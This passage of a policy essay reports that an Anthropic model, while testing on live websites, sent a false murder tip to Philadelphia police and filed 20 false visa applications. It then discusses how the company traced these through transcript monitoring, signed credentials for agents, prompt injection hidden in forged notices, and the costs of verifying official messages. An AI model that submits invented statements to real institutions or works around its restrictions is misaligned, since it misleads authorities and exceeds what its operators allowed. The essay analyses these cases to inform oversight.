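ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, filled in the form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions told it not to open or use accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or "submit anything destructive", but they did not prohibit sending a form.

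The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Police officials did not explain why the system had flagged it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic ended the test the day it found the tip, and says it told the police as soon as it completed its technical review.

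The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes their real-world impact as minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that most of the cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because Claude's instructions allowed it to send a form, so it had no restriction to work around. It does not seem to have distinguished a sample witness statement from a real one.

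In other tests, Claude filed 20 false visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them when Anthropic discovered them.

The police had little chance of recognising the tip as AI-generated. It was short and vague, as many honest tips are, and it had no name or contact details. A tip line has to accept anonymous tips because witnesses may be afraid. The spam filter stopped this one, but nobody knows whether it also discards anonymous tips from real witnesses.

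Anthropic could trace the tip only because it keeps transcripts of what its models do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's separate review of hacking incidents, describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, just under 2 percent, and Claude then reviewed those. If someone had sent the same tip using a freely available model on a home computer, no company would have held a transcript, and the statement would still have looked like it came from an anonymous witness.

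Reporting deadlines would not have helped much. The tip injured nobody and did not involve Claude deceiving its developer, so it was probably not a critical safety incident under California law. Even if it had been, California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. Anthropic told the police on the ninth day after it found the tip, which would have met California's deadline but not New York's. The 72 days before discovery would not have counted under either law. A useful rule for agents that act on real websites would also limit how long a company may take to review their records.

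The case did prompt some action. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes the administration taking a more active role after Anthropic's disclosures, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) reports that it demanded incident reports and corrective action. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This should prevent similar accidents in its tests, but customers' agents still use the live web.

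### Proof of authority for agents

If the tip had carried a reliable label linking it to Anthropic, the police could have called the company the next morning. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent needs an "address", such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that society can reach and penalise it. The paper compares this with maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship whose owner is out of reach and sell it to pay for the damage it caused. It is mainly concerned with agents whose owners have died or cannot be found. Anthropic was easy to find, so a label with the company's name would have been enough.

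An address identifies an agent but does not show what it may do, so the agent also needs proof that someone with authority has given it a particular task. Suppose a county court wants an agent to send hearing reminders. The court writes a short file containing the agent's public key, the one permitted action ("send reminders in traffic cases") and an expiry date, then signs it with the court's private key. The agent attaches this file to every reminder and signs the reminder with its own key.

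The recipient's phone can then check the message automatically. It confirms that the court signed the file, that the signature on the reminder matches the agent's key in the file, that the message matches the permitted action, and that the permission has not expired or been cancelled by the court. If hackers took over the agent and used it to demand a fine, both signatures would be valid, but the message would fail the third check because the court had authorised only reminders. Checking an ordinary signature on the message would not detect this misuse.

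Most of the parts exist. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, approved a new version of its format for signed credentials in 2025. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the login standards that let one website act for a user on another, so that an agent would carry proof of who sent it and what it was allowed to do. Institutions would still have to agree on who vouches for the keys, the role in which DigiNotar failed.

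Criminals would leave out the proof, and a police line that accepts anonymous tips cannot reject every message that lacks it. A dishonest agent could therefore pass as an anonymous witness. The method works better where the recipient can refuse everything unsigned. A bank could do this with freezing orders from a known list of courts, and a company could do it with demands for customer data from known police forces.

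Agents will also read official papers for their owners, which could make checking much cheaper. In the invented district with 200 genuine notices a month, a phone call costing $20 in time was worthwhile until there were 2,800 fakes. If an agent could look up a notice in the court's records just as reliably for $1, checking would be worthwhile until there were 59,800. But a forger could hide text in a false notice telling the agent to pay at once, a trick known as prompt injection. An owner can limit the damage by letting the agent check notices but not spend money.

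### The cost of answering "is this real?"

Until agents or look-up pages handle these enquiries, people will phone and staff will have to answer. If a court receives 1,000 enquiries a day and each takes five minutes, answering them takes about 83 hours, which would occupy about 10 full-time staff working eight-hour days. Ten times as many enquiries would require about 104 staff.

These figures are too low because nobody spends all eight hours on the phone. If each person answered for six hours a day, the court would need about 14 people for 1,000 enquiries and 139 for 10,000. People also tend to ask all at once. The 200 or so who came to the Denver courthouse in May arrived within two hours, so spending five minutes on each would have kept more than eight clerks busy throughout.

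The sender's costs hardly change. If one recipient in a hundred phones the court, a million texts produce 10,000 calls, and a gang can send another million next week. A look-up page that handled nine in ten enquiries would cut the staff needed from 139 to about 14. An AI system could answer many of the remaining calls, but if it gave wrong answers to 1% of 10,000 callers a day, a hundred people a day would trust a fake or ignore a genuine summons because of advice from the court.

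### Who should act

The case for leaving false officials to the police and the banks is strong for digital arrests, which have relied mostly on human callers and ordinary bank transfers. Closing mule accounts and prosecuting the landlords of scam compounds would probably protect more Indian pensioners than any rule about image generators. The case is weaker for written fraud such as False Witness, where ChatGPT did much of the translation. It does not extend to false filings under AI laws, invented quotations in court orders or forms that agents submit by accident, because police raids cannot solve those problems.

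AI companies can see records that nobody else can. OpenAI found False Witness by reading what its users had typed, and Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip in its own records. Refusals have done less so far, since the image generators in FVH-Bench refused only about one harmful request in 40. Stricter refusals would hinder film-makers and fraud trainers, who need pictures of false warrants, and might hinder courts that want help with real ones. Users can also download open-weight models and retrain them until they stop refusing. Company safeguards are therefore more useful for stopping careless forgers and providing evidence than for stopping a gang with its own technical staff. The case for requiring companies to search their agents' records promptly is stronger, because it applies even when nobody has bad intentions.

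The main advantage of state-run authentication over labels and refusals is that it works the same way whether a forger used AI, a photocopier or a stolen letterhead. It suits AI regulators particularly well because they deal with so few companies. But it protects one channel at a time and gives the state more control over who can send messages. It also confirms only who sent a message, so it would have verified every Robodebt letter as genuine.

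A human or in-person step protects people from some of these unlawful but authentic decisions as well as from forgeries. India's Supreme Court took this approach when it refused to let police send notices to appear over WhatsApp. In the European Union, Article 22 of the data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone. The person reviewing a decision needs enough time and authority to refuse to approve it. Human review can still fail, as it did when Judge Wingate issued an order containing invented quotations.

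In-person service is also expensive. If an officer needs an hour to deliver a paper and explain it, 1,000 papers a day would occupy 125 officers, so it makes sense only for official acts that can take away someone's liberty, home or savings. It would not stop every impostor, since gangs in several countries already send couriers to collect cash at victims' doors. But a false officer who has to appear in person can visit only a few people a day and risks arrest each time, while the senders of the court texts could reach people in several states remotely.
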